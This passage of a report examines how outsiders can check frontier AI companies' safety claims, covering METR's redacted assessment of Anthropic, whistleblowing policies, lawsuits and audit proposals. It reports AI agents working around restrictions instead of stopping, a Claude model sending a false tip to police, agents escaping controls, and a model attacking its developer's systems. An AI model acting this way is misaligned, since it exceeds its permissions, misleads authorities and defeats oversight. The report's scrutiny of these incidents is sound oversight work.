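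The benchmark evidence alone gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed any particular threshold, but it gave Mowshowitz a figure he could use to challenge the threshold decision in the Mythos 5.2 card, which came out a few days later.

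*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. That right is much broader than the categories in Anthropic's October announcement, so the October terms may not have applied.

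A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore relies somewhat less on Anthropic and more on METR. This is still an improvement, since METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic's evidence and disclose the redactions.

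Access also can't reveal problems unless someone looks for them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and raised its past estimate of chemical and biological risk because of it. A system card published during those months could describe only the protection Anthropic believed it had.

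### A false tip to the police

Some important evidence does not yet exist when a company writes its release paper. On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

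| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 and its system card |
| July 2026 | The model submits the false tip |
| About two months later | Anthropic has found the incident and reported it |
| 9 October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its account of the unintended actions |

The system card came out nine months before the false tip and almost a year before the disclosure, so it could not have described the incident or the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which the police called "unacceptable". That delay reflects Anthropic's supervision more than the model. The card could have included tests of whether Haiku tends to work around restrictions, and a high rate would have been a useful warning. Anthropic had also released several newer models by July and had little reason to discuss Haiku in their system cards.

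An outside test could have found the same tendency in Haiku, but it could not have revealed that Anthropic was running the model with access to live websites. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Customers and police can confirm parts of such an account, but the public depends on Anthropic for the number of cases and for assurance that it searched its records thoroughly. Сизов notes that new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two from late August, and that this strengthened calls for independent checks.

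### Staff and courts

Employees can see when a release paper and the company's practice differ, but they need a safe way to report it. The Future of Life Institute asked which concerns each company's whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. Anthropic and Meta selected the option for misleading statements about AI and differences between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not, but it selected the other four options, such as breaches of the safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns. An OpenAI employee who thought a system card was misleading might still be covered by one of those. The institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage former employees from speaking publicly.

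Lawsuits can force companies to produce records they would not publish. If California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack reaches the exchange of evidence, internal messages could show when employees noticed that agents had escaped and which controls were working at the time. Until then, the state's account of OpenAI's earlier safety work remains an allegation.

### The Chinese side

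Much less of this evidence concerns Chinese companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment, all of them American. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, but Concordia tested a model and did not station people inside the company.

Z.ai's survey answers are the best Chinese evidence on internal deployment, and they also suggest that the company ran some tests it did not publish. Z.ai appears to have told the institute that it trained a model to perform better in one or two high-risk areas, to see how dangerous it could become. The institute found no account of such testing in the GLM-5 report. If this reading of Z.ai's answer is right, the absence of a test from the report was not a reliable sign that Z.ai had not run it. However, the answer included no results, so it is weak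 evidence that the testing was good.

The press report of a private DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 contains too little detail to confirm or correct a particular paper. MiniMax's statement that M4 had attacked the company's own systems more closely resembles Anthropic's October disclosure, because both companies revealed an embarrassing internal event and decided how much of it to tell.

### Proposals for regular audits

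The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI exist because the companies agreed to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more regular system, in which outside experts with secure access to private information would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the proposal being adopted.

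Under the proposal, an auditor would examine the whole company instead of one model. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions and divides its computing power. This would cover most of what release papers leave out. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change. For example, if an auditor approved a test environment because it had no internet connection, the approval would lapse as soon as someone connected it.

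Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier developers. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more private information and less trust in the company's own statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at the third or fourth level, so even a developer that passed the best audit now possible could in principle have misled its auditors.

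METR's work suggests that money is not the main difficulty in auditing AI companies. Studying one question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. At that rate, studying all four kinds of risk at five companies every year would take about eleven full-time auditors. A full audit would certainly need more, but large developers could easily afford it. Qualified people are harder to find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

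Secrecy is a more serious problem because some of the private information could help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a shortened or redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would have helped with METR's report on Anthropic, since a regulator could have checked whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions. The British committee could only accept Anthropic's refusal or try to persuade the company to reconsider.

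The sharpest dispute is about METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

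METR is partly independent of Anthropic. It is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and its reviews have embarrassed the company more than once. But it used free tokens from Anthropic and could not do this work without the company's cooperation. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial part of that standard much better than the operational part.

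Brundage and colleagues suggest protections such as waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation, similar to the one that oversees US financial auditors. These rules would reduce personal and financial conflicts of interest, but only a legal duty to be audited can stop a company from ending its audits. Illinois will impose that duty in 2028, although a company with a weak framework could still pass the audit.
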